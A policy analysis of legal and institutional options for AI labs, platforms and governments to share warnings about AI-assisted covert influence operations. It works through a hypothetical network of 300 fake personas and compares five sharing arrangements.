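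A judge in Dallas dismissed X's case in March 2026 because X had not shown the kind of harm that federal antitrust law requires. The World Federation of Advertisers still settled in July and promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). X has appealed the dismissal of its claims against the brands. The Justice Department backed X in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reports that Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others have asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling.

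The legal comparison with GARM is loose, because GARM's members could steer billions of dollars of spending, while a group that exchanges warnings about fake accounts withholds nothing. The practical comparison is closer, because a small industry body can win in court and still close. X is also one of the platforms that labs most need to warn, and it left the terrorism database in 2025, so a sharing group would have to consider it both a possible member and a possible plaintiff.

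In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The suit concerns the pace of new models, which affects what customers can buy far more directly than a tip about a Russian network does. But it may make lawyers nervous about any meeting between labs, particularly one where release dates might come up.

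Most antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems about right for influence operations. An exemption would need an act of Congress, which has been unable to agree on renewing the existing one, while the agencies could issue a new statement themselves. In the meantime, a sharing group could reduce its antitrust risk by putting in writing that each member makes its own decision about every account, and by keeping user numbers, prices and product plans out of the exchange.

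## What part should governments play?

Governments write the rules for companies that warn one another, and they could also send or receive warnings themselves. US agencies warned platforms about foreign campaigns for several years, but in 2025 the Trump administration closed or shrank the main units that worked on foreign influence.

### What governments add, and what they put at risk

A government can learn things that no company can. OpenAI had to guess at Dark Clark's connection to Politology from what the operators typed. An intelligence service might intercept their messages or recruit one of them. Governments can also seize domains and search accounts. In July 2024 the US Justice Department seized two domains and searched 968 X accounts that it tied to a Russian bot farm, which used AI to invent personas. Two months later it seized 32 domains from Doppelganger, a Russian operation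 that imitated real news sites.

The same powers make an official's request hard to refuse. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court described two different kinds of contact between officials and platforms. Until mid-2022, the federal cybersecurity agency forwarded other people's reports of election falsehoods to platforms, typically with a note that it would neither reward nor punish a company for its response. But a White House official who was unhappy with Facebook's handling of vaccine misinformation wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it."

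The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Facebook can remove a post that the government couldn't ban. If officials force the removal, however, a court may treat it as the government's own act. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches also apply only to the government, so a lab can search its own logs without a warrant. But if it searches on the government's behalf, a judge may treat it as a government agent and exclude the evidence. The federal law on child abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look for it.

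Even a polite warning can do harm if it is vague. Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms that Russia might leak hacked material. Several of them then suppressed a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter because they believed it came from a Russian operation. The laptop was genuine. The FBI had given the platforms nothing they could use to check whether the story was part of a Russian leak.

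### What *Murthy v. Missouri* decided

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials over posts that platforms had restricted, mainly about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A district judge ordered agencies to stop pressing platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably coerced the companies.

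In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed this 6–3, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Each plaintiff needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts. The platforms also had their own reasons to act. Facebook had tightened its COVID-19 rules before White House officials began contacting it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a post broke no rule.

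One plaintiff, the news site owner Jim Hoft, pointed to a government spreadsheet of flagged posts. It showed that a private group had alerted Twitter to an article on Hoft's site, but not whether Twitter acted on the alert. If a lab's warning reached a platform through an agency, a user who then lost an account would also struggle to show that the warning was the reason, and probably wouldn't have a record like the spreadsheet.

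In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court took no view on the appeals court's test for when persuasion becomes coercion. It also noted that proving a link to a past restriction would matter much more in a suit for money than in one seeking an order about future conduct. FIRE, a free-speech group, pointed out that the justices had unanimously confirmed only weeks earlier that the government can't censor people by coercing private companies. The rule against coercion therefore stands, but it is hard to enforce. Alito (2024) dissented, arguing that at least one plaintiff had shown enough to sue.

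EPIC's *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) welcomed the ruling because it let officials share information with platforms about misinformation campaigns. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, objected that official pressure may now be impossible to challenge in practice unless the companies themselves sue. Both are probably right, since the ruling makes it easier for officials to send careful tips and also to make veiled threats.

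### The settlements of 2026

The Trump administration, which agreed with the plaintiffs, settled the Missouri case in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the cybersecurity agency from threatening platforms with punishment to make them remove protected speech, and from dictating their moderation decisions. The decree lasts ten years, but it protects only the plaintiffs' posts on five named platforms and doesn't bind the FBI. It expressly lets agencies give platforms information that the companies "are free to use as they wish".

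A second settlement is more closely related to foreign propaganda. The conservative outlets The Daily Wire and The Federalist, together with Texas, had accused the State Department of promoting tools that led to the suppression of their work. The *Consent Decree* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas bars the department until 2036 from using technology to suppress Americans' protected speech, or from working with foreign governments or nonprofits to do so. The department may still work with them against foreign threats to national security. In May 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) also settled with Alex Berenson, a writer who had sued over a ban from Twitter.

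The published terms of the two decrees would not stop an agency from telling Meta about a Russian network. Even the original 2023 order against the agencies let officials warn platforms about national security threats, as FIRE explained at the time. But operators pose as Americans and hire real ones. An agency employee who can't tell which accounts are foreign might reasonably decide that it is safer to say nothing than to send a tip that turns out to concern an American's speech.

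### The units that closed

| US unit | What it did | What happened | Official reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and worked with platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 | Free up resources; end the risk of "weaponization" |
| State Department's counter-disinformation office, formerly the Global Engagement Center | Countered foreign propaganda | The center's mandate lapsed in December 2024; Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025 | Cost; censorship of Americans |
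| Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the intelligence director's office | Coordinated intelligence on foreign influence and warned the public | Director Tulsi Gabbard reduced it in August 2025 and moved its core functions elsewhere | Redundancy; censorship; cost |

Bondi's order, which FARA.us quotes, also limited criminal charges under the foreign agent laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage. King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) pointed out that, read literally, this could exclude influence operations, because they spread information inside the country rather than taking it out. NBC Connecticut noted that the order came despite years of intelligence warnings that covert influence was a growing threat.

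Rubio said that the State Department office had cost more than $50 million a year and spent millions "to actively silence and censor the voices of Americans", according to Fox News' *Rubio announces closure of State Department effort*. Democrats replied that closing it would leave Russia and China unopposed, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*.

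The administration's best evidence for its censorship charge against the intelligence center dates from before the center existed. ODNI, the intelligence director's office, says a predecessor unit coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the 2020 laptop story. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* says the center never recommended censoring anyone, and defends it mostly on its record in 2024, when it exposed a fake Russian video of someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania and publicized Iranian efforts against Trump. The two accounts mostly describe different periods, so a bad decision in 2020 could justify stricter rules without showing that the 2024 work was harmful.

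ODNI also argued that the center was redundant because other intelligence offices already monitored foreign influence. That argument was weaker by August 2025 than it would have been a year earlier, because the administration had already shut down related units at the FBI and the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments. The expected saving was at least $7 million a year, about 1% of what Gabbard planned to save overall. By law the center can't close before the end of 2028, but Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million* quotes a researcher at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, as saying that Gabbard was ending it "in all but name".

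### The White House task force

In October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February, to address difficult policy questions. It commissioned a report on three risks (cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models), which don't include influence operations.

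The group set up a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. At a meeting on November 12, members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). They also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members only discussed these ideas, which have the same problem as CISA 2015, whose definitions leave out most fake personas.

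*As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that once warned platforms about election falsehoods, has been missing from the task force's public work. The agency has lost roughly a third of its staff under Trump, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) quotes Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance as saying that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to take part in AI policy. A separate AI clearinghouse for software flaws went to the Treasury instead. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) criticized that choice because they think the Treasury lacks the expertise.

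Voluntary commitments may offer a more direct route. AI companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, and the White House said in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord already brings together several of the labs and platform owners that would need to exchange warnings. But the published commitments concern the companies' own safety controls, and a duty to warn one another about propaganda would extend them considerably.

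### The European approach

The EU mostly regulates how companies manage the risk and leaves investigation to national agencies and researchers. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from fake accounts. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't require platforms to warn one another.

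The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which companies join voluntarily, became part of the Digital Services Act's framework in July 2025. Platforms that accept the relevant commitment agree to share information about influence operations that cross services and to watch for known operators who move from one service to another. The code also asks them to report how many actions resulted from sharing, which would be a better measure of whether sharing works than a count of meetings.

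X left the code in 2023. In March 2025 the EU's diplomatic service reported that X accounted for 88% of the activity it had detected in a year of foreign manipulation cases. Researchers may have looked there more often, but a scheme without X clearly misses a lot. The code was also written for platforms and advertisers rather than AI labs, so it does little to connect Telegram or X with the companies whose models produce the posts.

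Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how hard this work is even under EU rules. A little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, won the first round after a surge on TikTok. Romania's president released intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign that resembled Russian operations, and the constitutional court annulled the vote. The European Commission then opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks. Romanian journalists later reported that a rival domestic party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns in the documents, apparently without meaning to help Georgescu. Their reporting doesn't rule out Russian involvement, but it shows that even a government with secret intelligence can release an incomplete picture, with much greater consequences than a mistaken tip between companies.

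The FIMI-ISAC, named after the EU's term "foreign information manipulation and interference", is a sharing center for research groups and nonprofits that track foreign campaigns. Its members published joint findings on the 2024 elections and pooled their monitoring of the German, Polish and Moldovan elections in 2025. This is decent evidence that competing research groups can work together, but their reports include little about what platforms removed as a result. The members mostly see public posts, so they can't supply the prompts or login records that labs and platforms hold.

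France's VIGINUM is a useful model for a government role. It works from publicly available content, is overseen by an ethics committee, and publishes technical reports that others can check. This kind of public work led OpenAI to correct its rating of Stop News. Because VIGINUM relies on public data, it can't see who is behind a well-disguised account.

### Should AI companies have to report?

The Tumbler Ridge shooting turned the question of when AI companies should report users to police from a technical one into a political one. OpenAI hadn't told police about the shooter's account because it judged that the chats didn't show a credible and imminent plan. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national standard on when AI companies must alert police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and did not rule out legislation. OpenAI no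 longer requires a user to reveal a target, a method and a time before it contacts police, and said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

Some reporting duties already existed. Under the Digital Services Act, companies that host users' content must tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is unsettled how far this covers chatbots. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines these as incidents such as stolen models, loss of control and catastrophic harm, so developers wouldn't have to report a propagandist who uses a chatbot as intended.

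Threats to life justify a much lower threshold for reporting than covert persuasion does. If a wrong report does 1 unit of harm and a correct one prevents B units, reporting is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds 1/(1 + B). If a correct report prevents 1,000 units of harm, a lab should report at a probability of about 0.1%. If it prevents 2 units, as might be true of a typical network with almost no followers, the lab should wait until it is at least 33% sure. These numbers are invented, and the 0.1% threshold may be too low because a police visit to an innocent person can go badly wrong, but the gap between the two thresholds is large under almost any assumptions.

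The best recipient also differs between the two kinds of report. Police can visit someone who is planning a shooting, and people may die if the report is delayed. If the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators are in China and have broken no US law, police can do very little, while X can close the accounts the same day. A law that sent such reports to a government office would add a step before the warning reached anyone who could act on it. It would also probably lead companies to file reports defensively, as fines have led banks to do.

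A narrower duty would be easier to defend. A law could require a lab to publish how many state-linked networks it found and how many companies it warned, without making it give the government anyone's name. The lab could still define "state-linked" narrowly, though.

### When the government is the problem

Reports about covert foreign influence give a government a list of people it can accuse of being foreign agents. In September 2025 a US presidential memorandum on political violence directed investigators to look for violations of the foreign agents law by nonprofits and by Americans with close foreign ties. Some of those people may have broken the law. But a list from a lab would also include activists and journalists flagged by mistake, and it would be most dangerous if it reached officials who already suspected them.

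Labs also operate in many countries, and a reporting duty in one would set a precedent that other governments could cite. In 2024, Georgia passed a law requiring organizations that get more than 20% of their funding from abroad to register as serving a foreign power's interests. If Georgia required AI companies to report foreign influence, it could demand the chats of a local election monitor with a European grant.

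Governments also run influence operations. Journalists revealed in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines. If an AI lab found a similar campaign and had to report it to the US government, it would be warning the operator. Companies can avoid this by warning each other directly, as long as no official can veto the warnings.

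The Stored Communications Act may stop a lab from volunteering even a login address to the FBI, but the FBI can tell a lab or platform what it knows. Specific details from the FBI give companies something to check without giving the government new data about users. The agency could put each warning in writing, state that the recipient may ignore it, and let the company publish it after a fixed period. This wouldn't stop a president from punishing a platform, but the written record would help someone prove the link between government pressure and a platform's moderation decisions, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* couldn't do.

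## How would the proposed arrangements handle a real case?

Companies, researchers and officials have suggested many ways to exchange warnings about AI misuse. Those for influence operations fall into five arrangements. Only one, private tips, is in regular use, so for the other four the table gives terms that a working version would plausibly need.

| Arrangement | Who joins | What triggers sharing | What they send | Who checks it | Who pays |
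| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private tips | Any two companies whose investigators know each other | An investigator thinks the other company would want to know | Whatever the sender's lawyers approve | The recipient | Each company, for its own staff |
| Closed club | Leading AI developers and large platforms, under one contract | Evidence that an operation uses a member's service | A standard record, to all members or only those concerned | The recipient | Members, through fees |
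| Independent clearinghouse | Labs, platforms of any size, perhaps research groups | The same evidence, or a member's question | A full record to the center, which forwards the relevant parts | The center's analysts, then the recipient | Mostly the large members |
| Legal permission | Any lab or platform that registers | Reasonable suspicion of a covert, state-linked operation | Account records and relevant parts of chats | The recipient | Each company; the government pays for the register |
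| Compulsory reports | Every large lab | A legal threshold of suspicion | A form that names the suspects | A government office | Labs pay to file, taxpayers pay for the office |

### Forty accounts and 300 personas

Suppose that three weeks before a US state's election for governor, a lab finds 40 accounts drafting posts for 300 fake personas posing as local nurses, students and farmers. Of these personas, 190 are on a large video app, 90 on a large microblogging site and 20 on a small discussion forum with two part-time moderators.

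Thirty-four of the accounts clearly belong to the operators. These accounts share two payment cards and the same VPN servers, and the operators use them to have the model polish weekly reports for a client. One report mentions a foreign ministry's budget, which suggests a state link but doesn't prove one. An operator has also pasted in a spreadsheet with the handles of all 300 personas.

The other six accounts may belong to freelancers who live in the state. They log in from home connections, and one asked the model how to invoice a marketing agency. Like the researchers Dark Clark hired, they seem to believe the work is genuine. The agency publishes their drafts through the personas, so the freelancers don't control any fake accounts. If a platform searched for their email addresses, it would probably find their own profiles, with real names and family photos.

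The spreadsheet is the lab's best evidence and the hardest to send. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the handles in it count as message contents, and the lab needs an exception, such as the user's consent, to share them. The operators' email addresses are account records, which the lab may give to another company. If even a few of those 34 addresses match the personas' sign-up details, a platform can look for other accounts that share a device or login with the matches.

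### Private tips

The lab's investigators email people they know at the video app and the microblogging site. This might take two or three days, mostly because of the lawyers, but that is a guess, since no company publishes how long its tips take. The two platforms could then check and remove up to 280 of the personas.

Nobody at the lab knows the forum's moderators. An investigator could write to the forum's contact address, but the moderators would have good reason to distrust a stranger's list of accounts to remove, because operators also forge complaints. The 20 personas on the forum would probably stay up, and the operators could move more of their work there.

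The six freelancers do fairly well, because an investigator writing to a colleague can leave them out or explain the doubt about them in a sentence the colleague will probably read. The lab bears most of the legal risk, because it has no safe harbor and Section 230 gives the platforms a good defense if they close the wrong account.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told US lawmakers that companies need quick channels for sharing new information about AI threats with the government and with one another, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

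### A closed club

The Frontier Model Forum already has a contract, antitrust procedures and a secure way to exchange files. To handle this case, it would have to admit more platforms and add influence operations to the subjects the contract covers.

The agreement would also have to let members use a warning to remove fake accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, which the original announcement of the agreement did not include. Members may, for example, profile threat actors and improve systems that detect misuse. Meta's investigators could probably use a warning to build a profile of this network. Removing its Facebook accounts is harder to justify, because the Forum intends all nine uses to make frontier AI safer and more secure.

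The labs shared information about copied models through the Forum, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026), so the agreement may be more flexible than it looks. But copying costs the members money, which gives them a financial reason to share that they lack in the case of the fake nurses.

The Forum reasonably argues that it should stay narrow because a well-defined set of risks brings together the staff who work on them, while a vague mandate sends people too much low-value information. A separate group for influence operations, with its own members and terms, would avoid most of that problem, because biosecurity staff would not receive tips about fake accounts.

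Suppose the club in the worked case has ten members, including both large platforms. The lab needs a day or two for legal review, then uploads one record that the other nine members can read within minutes. The other labs can search their own sign-up records for the 34 addresses. This is the club's main advantage over private tips, since operators often spread their work across several companies' models. The small forum probably isn't a member, so it wouldn't receive the record.

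If the lab includes the freelancers, nine companies will see their names instead of two. Another lab might ban them immediately, cutting them off from a tool they use for other work. Under a rule like Lantern's, which limits especially sensitive signals to the company directly concerned, the lab would probably not send the six names to anyone, because none of the freelancers runs a persona.

An outsider could still sue the lab, but if a platform acted without checking, the members' contract could require it to cover the costs. The members would share any antitrust risk.

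### An independent clearinghouse

A clearinghouse would have its own analysts, who could check a warning and pass it to companies the sender doesn't know. The US government has planned a related body since July 2025, when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job jointly to Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's AI standards center. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector such as banking.

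In February 2026, the AI-ISAC was still being planned. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency, who called it a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date. He said officials were still weighing how much of the leadership should come from government and how much from industry. The administration has since started related projects. One is the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, which will help decide which fixes to distribute first, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

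Even a finished AI-ISAC might be of little use in this case. Under the Action Plan, it would share information about AI security threats with critical infrastructure sectors, and the 300 personas don't threaten those sectors. If Homeland Security ran the AI-ISAC, the Stored Communications Act could also stop a lab from sending it even an operator's email address.

An industry-run center would avoid that legal problem. Large US telecom companies have chosen this design for a new private ISAC, which will admit only industry members and keep government agencies out of its internal channels (Teleinfo Today, 2026). The older telecom center is housed in the federal cybersecurity agency, which made some companies wary of giving it confidential information.

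Some groups doubt that AI needs a new center. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology industry's sharing center, IT-ISAC, argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. The argument is good when applied to hacking, which existing centers already cover, but influence operations have only the FIMI-ISAC, whose members mostly see public posts.

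The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacles to cyber threat sharing a myth and blames government-run clearinghouses for failing to deliver timely, useful information. The record of the federal government's automated feed supports the complaint about clearinghouses. The claim about legal obstacles rests on antitrust policy for cyber threats, so it doesn't settle much about legal obstacles to sharing information on personas.

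Other proposals would give the government a larger role. In August 2026 Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector, with the federal cybersecurity agency responsible for cyberthreats to the sector. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, this would give companies free security services and real-time threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead. The designation could help protect labs from attack, but it wouldn't connect them to a discussion forum.

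*Coordinated Disclosure* (2024) proposed a central point where developers would privately report dangerous model capabilities to the government. It described this as a minimum, so companies could still exchange information in other ways. A center for reports on influence operations could also leave companies free to share directly, because investigators who already trust each other shouldn't have to wait for a third party.

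Suppose an industry-run center offers small platforms free membership. The lab sends its full record after two days of legal review. The center's analysts take three more days to compare it with other members' reports, then send each platform only the accounts on its own service. The forum's moderators get 20 handles and an explanation from an organization they already know, so for the first time someone can act on each of the 300 personas. However, the analysts' three days are a seventh of the time left before the election, so the center would need a way to forward urgent warnings before checking them, labeled as unchecked.

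The analysts could hold back the six names and ask the lab for more evidence. But the center would store every member's suspects in one place, and a leak or a subpoena could expose the freelancers long after the election. The center should therefore delete uncertain names quickly. The lab would remain liable for what it wrote, and anyone the center wrongly accused could sue the center too.

### The AI threat fusion center

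Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher who previously directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, makes a more detailed proposal for a government center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). She wants an AI Threat Fusion Center where frontier AI companies and intelligence agencies exchange classified information. She was responding to events in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to take down two models over a disputed safety problem and then agreed to their return on June 30. She thinks both sides had to improvise because they had no routine way to share facts.

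The center would work roughly like this:

- **What companies send:** patterns of suspicious behavior, high-risk prompts and outputs, and evidence of foreign misuse, but not identifiable user logs.
- **What they get back:** government intelligence about real threats, partly in versions with the most secret details removed.
- **Protections:** regulators and police could not use the data to punish companies, and companies that share in good faith would get a safe harbor.
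- **Staff and money:** a small core of people with security clearances, with government and companies sharing the costs and lending staff.
- **First subject:** biological weapons risks.

Other organizations want something similar. Hersman notes that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a federal "fusion point" for AI risk information. The think tank CNAS (2025) calls the present situation insufficient because technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up.

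The 34 operators' accounts could count as evidence of foreign misuse, so the lab could report them to the fusion center. But without handles or email addresses, a platform would have nothing to look up. The center would instead help with attribution, since an analyst with access to intercepted messages might know whether the marketing agency works for the foreign ministry. That answer could well be classified, and the forum's moderators won't have security clearances. Hersman designed the center for weapons threats, where access to secrets matters much more than it does here.

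### A legal permission

A version of Section 314(b) for AI companies would make it legally safer to share intelligence through private tips, a club or an industry-run center, but it wouldn't create a new channel. Hersman wants safe harbors like those in CISA 2015, and the Frontier Model Forum asks for clearer legal protections because uncertainty about what companies may share discourages sharing. Neither proposes a law specifically for influence operations.

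Suppose Congress copied the bank rule's main terms, including yearly registration, a reasonable suspicion requirement and limits on use, and explicitly overrode the Stored Communications Act. The lab would check that both large platforms had registered and could then send them the spreadsheet the same day, along with the parts of the chats that explain it. No other arrangement would get the best evidence to the platforms as quickly.

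The forum might not know about the register. If the law followed the bank rule strictly, the lab would lose its protection by warning an unregistered company, so a law meant to encourage sharing would give the lab a new reason not to warn the forum. Letting small platforms register online in a few minutes would mostly solve this.

The arrangements would protect the freelancers poorly. If the lab had a reasonable basis to suspect them, they probably couldn't sue it, and if the law followed the bank model, nobody would have to tell them about the warning. The harm from a mistake would shift from the lab to the person it wrongly suspected. Congress could reduce this harm by shielding senders from lawsuits only if they mark uncertain names and pass on corrections.

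Congress would also have to define a covert operation narrowly enough to exclude ordinary political opinions. It has renewed CISA 2015 only for short periods, so it looks unlikely to pass a new permission on a more sensitive subject soon. A US law also wouldn't remove the lab's duties under European data protection law.

### Compulsory reports

US proposals for compulsory reporting mostly concern disasters. One, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and would let them report near-misses voluntarily. The White House task force has discussed national reporting standards, but Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) notes that no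 rule yet specifies who must report, what triggers a report or when it is due.

The worked case would fall outside the disaster proposal, so a law that covered it would need a much broader trigger. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad triggers produce so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find, and that they may discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. It also says that joining a sharing group shouldn't itself create a duty to report. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in a narrow rule, but banks' experience with suspicious activity reports (SARs) supports the concern about volume.

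If the law gave labs 30 days to file, as banks usually have, the report could arrive nine days after the election. It would probably name all 40 accounts, because the lab could be fined for leaving out a real operator but not for including a freelancer.

The next step would depend on the government office. The *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, offers a rough model. For voluntary reports of AI security threats, it lists possible responses that include notifying victims and exposing an adversary's infrastructure. An office for influence operations would need a similar list and a short deadline for telling the platforms. Otherwise the report might sit in a database while the 300 personas kept posting. Officials who passed it on would have to avoid any hint of pressure to remove posts, particularly during an election.

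The operators are probably abroad, so the six freelancers may be the only suspects US police can easily reach. Officials could investigate them as unregistered foreign agents because of work they thought was for a local campaign. The lab would face little legal risk as long as it filed a report, assuming the law protected it the way bank reporting rules protect banks.

### How the five compare

In the table, "good" means the arrangement handles the problem well. E marks a score based mainly on the record of a comparable scheme or the wording of a law, and J marks a judgment. Even the E scores are based mostly on banking and cybersecurity, because nobody has measured how well any of the five arrangements works against influence operations.

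| Arrangement | Signal quality | False positives | Free riding | Privacy | Liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private tips | Good (E): OpenAI and Meta each found accounts through the other's tips, though companies mostly publicize successes | Good (J): a person reads the doubts and checks before acting | Fair (J): investigators return favors, but a lab that never looks has nothing to offer | Good (J): only the companies concerned see the names | Poor (E): CISA 2015 leaves out most fake personas |
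| Closed club | Good (E): security staff valued small trusted groups, but in only 14 interviews | Fair (J): members check for themselves, but one mistake can reach all of them | Good (E): the Cyber Threat Alliance requires contributions and has lasted | Fair (J): a contract limits use, but more companies see each name | Fair (J): members can agree to share costs, but outsiders can still sue |
| Independent clearinghouse | Fair (E): the US government's automated feed struggled with relevance, though good analysts could do better | Good (J): analysts can hold back doubtful names and send corrections to everyone | Poor (E): one contributor supplied most of the US feed in 2024 | Poor (J): one database holds every member's suspects | Fair (J): the center can vet warnings, but people can sue it as well as the lab |
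| Legal permission | Fair (J): labs could send their best evidence, but nobody has measured how accurate banks' warnings are | Poor (J): legal protection removes one reason to be careful | Poor (E): fewer than a quarter of registered institutions cited Section 314(b) in a SAR | Poor (J): companies could exchange private chats without telling the user | Good (E): Section 314(b) protects the sender, though no court has tested it |
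| Compulsory reports | Poor (E): at the median bank, only 4% of SARs led to questions from police | Poor (E): 45% of surveyed credit unions file SARs to protect themselves | Fair (J): every large lab must report, but one that never looks has little to file | Poor (J): innocent people end up in a government database | Fair (E): banks have protection when they report, but regulators can fine them for missing a case |
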